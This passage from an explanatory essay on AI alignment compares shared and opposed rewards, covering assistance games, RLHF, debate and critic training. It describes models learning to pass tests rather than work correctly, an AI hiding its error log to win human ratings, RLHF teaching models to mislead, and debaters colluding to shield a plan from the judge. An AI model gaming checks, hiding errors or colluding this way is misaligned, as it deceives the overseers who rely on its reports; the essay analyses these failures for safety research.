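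A shared reward can fail to serve its purpose even when the partners have no secret code. Anil and colleagues trained a verifier with a cooperative prover, and the verifier never learned to check claims. Polezhaev and colleagues trained a language-model critic that began writing out whole solutions. In both cases, the reward measured the pair's success but not whether each partner was doing its job.

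### The designed reward and the learned goal

The arguments about deference assume that the AI pursues the reward its designers chose. Modern models learn through gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. According to Astral Codex Ten, nobody knows how to use this process to give a model the goal of maximising a human's utility, or even to make it uncertain about that goal.

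Suppose the overseer and the model share a reward that depends on how many tests the billing program passes. One model might learn to write programs that drop no invoices, and another to write programs that pass tests. If the tests catch every defect, the two models earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour the first. If the tests miss some defects, the second model may earn more, because it can ignore those defects.

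Russell objected that the problem applies only to deep learning, and that future systems may combine it with methods that are easier to program. He gave the example of AlphaZero, which searches through possible moves using a procedure that programmers specify. AssistanceZero gives his objection some support, because it has a separate output for its estimate of the human's plan, which developers can inspect. But once trained, it worked equally well without the search, so the rest of the network had already learned what to do.

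Yudkowsky accepted that developers can train powerful systems that appear to pursue simple goals in well-defined artificial environments, at least while conditions resemble those in training. A game like Minecraft is such an environment, because its program can compare every block with the plan. He argued that nobody can do the same for objects in the outside world. A developer can reward a system for what a webcam shows, but not for the real paperclips in front of it. People could check the paperclips themselves, but this works only if the system can't fool or harm them.

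As the webcam also illustrates, the shared reward might still be calculated wrongly even if a model learned exactly the goal that its training rewarded. Emmons and colleagues treat RLHF as an assistance game in which the human can only choose between two examples of the AI's behaviour. In their version of the game, the human and the AI share a true reward, but the AI's final policy maximises an estimate of it based on those choices.

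In their example, an AI installs software with its error log turned off, and the installation succeeds half the time. The human can then run an experiment, worth +1 if the software is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without the log, the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the human does best to skip it and get 0. If the AI turns the log on, the human runs the experiment only after a success, and the average is 0.5. An AI rewarded for the true result therefore reveals its errors, while one rewarded according to a human's rating of what they saw may do better to hide them, as in the empty-log example from *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Emmons and colleagues also cite two experimental studies from 2024 in which training on human feedback taught language models to mislead people.

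Opposed rewards have the same two problems. A debater trained to win may learn some other goal that happened to win debates in training, and two copies of the same model may well learn the same one. The debater's reward also depends on the judge's verdict, and the critic trained by Kenton and colleagues learned to win with longer critiques. Making the overseer and the model opponents doesn't help either, because someone still has to decide who won.

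Giving models opposing rewards makes the designer less dependent on what any one model has learned. A critic doesn't have to share people's values to be useful, as long as it keeps looking for faults that the judge can recognise. It can also show the judge evidence that a model with a shared reward might have no incentive to reveal. In a zero-sum game, two players cannot both increase their rewards by colluding.

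This last protection disappears if the payoffs don't add to a constant. In the contest designed by Cai and colleagues, for example, the critic and the model receive a higher combined reward from a tie than from any other verdict. Even when payoffs are strictly opposed, the protection covers only the rewards that developers assign. Two models that had both learned to protect a plan from criticism could hold back in a debate, even though one of them would receive a lower reward, and the judge would see no serious objection to the argument.
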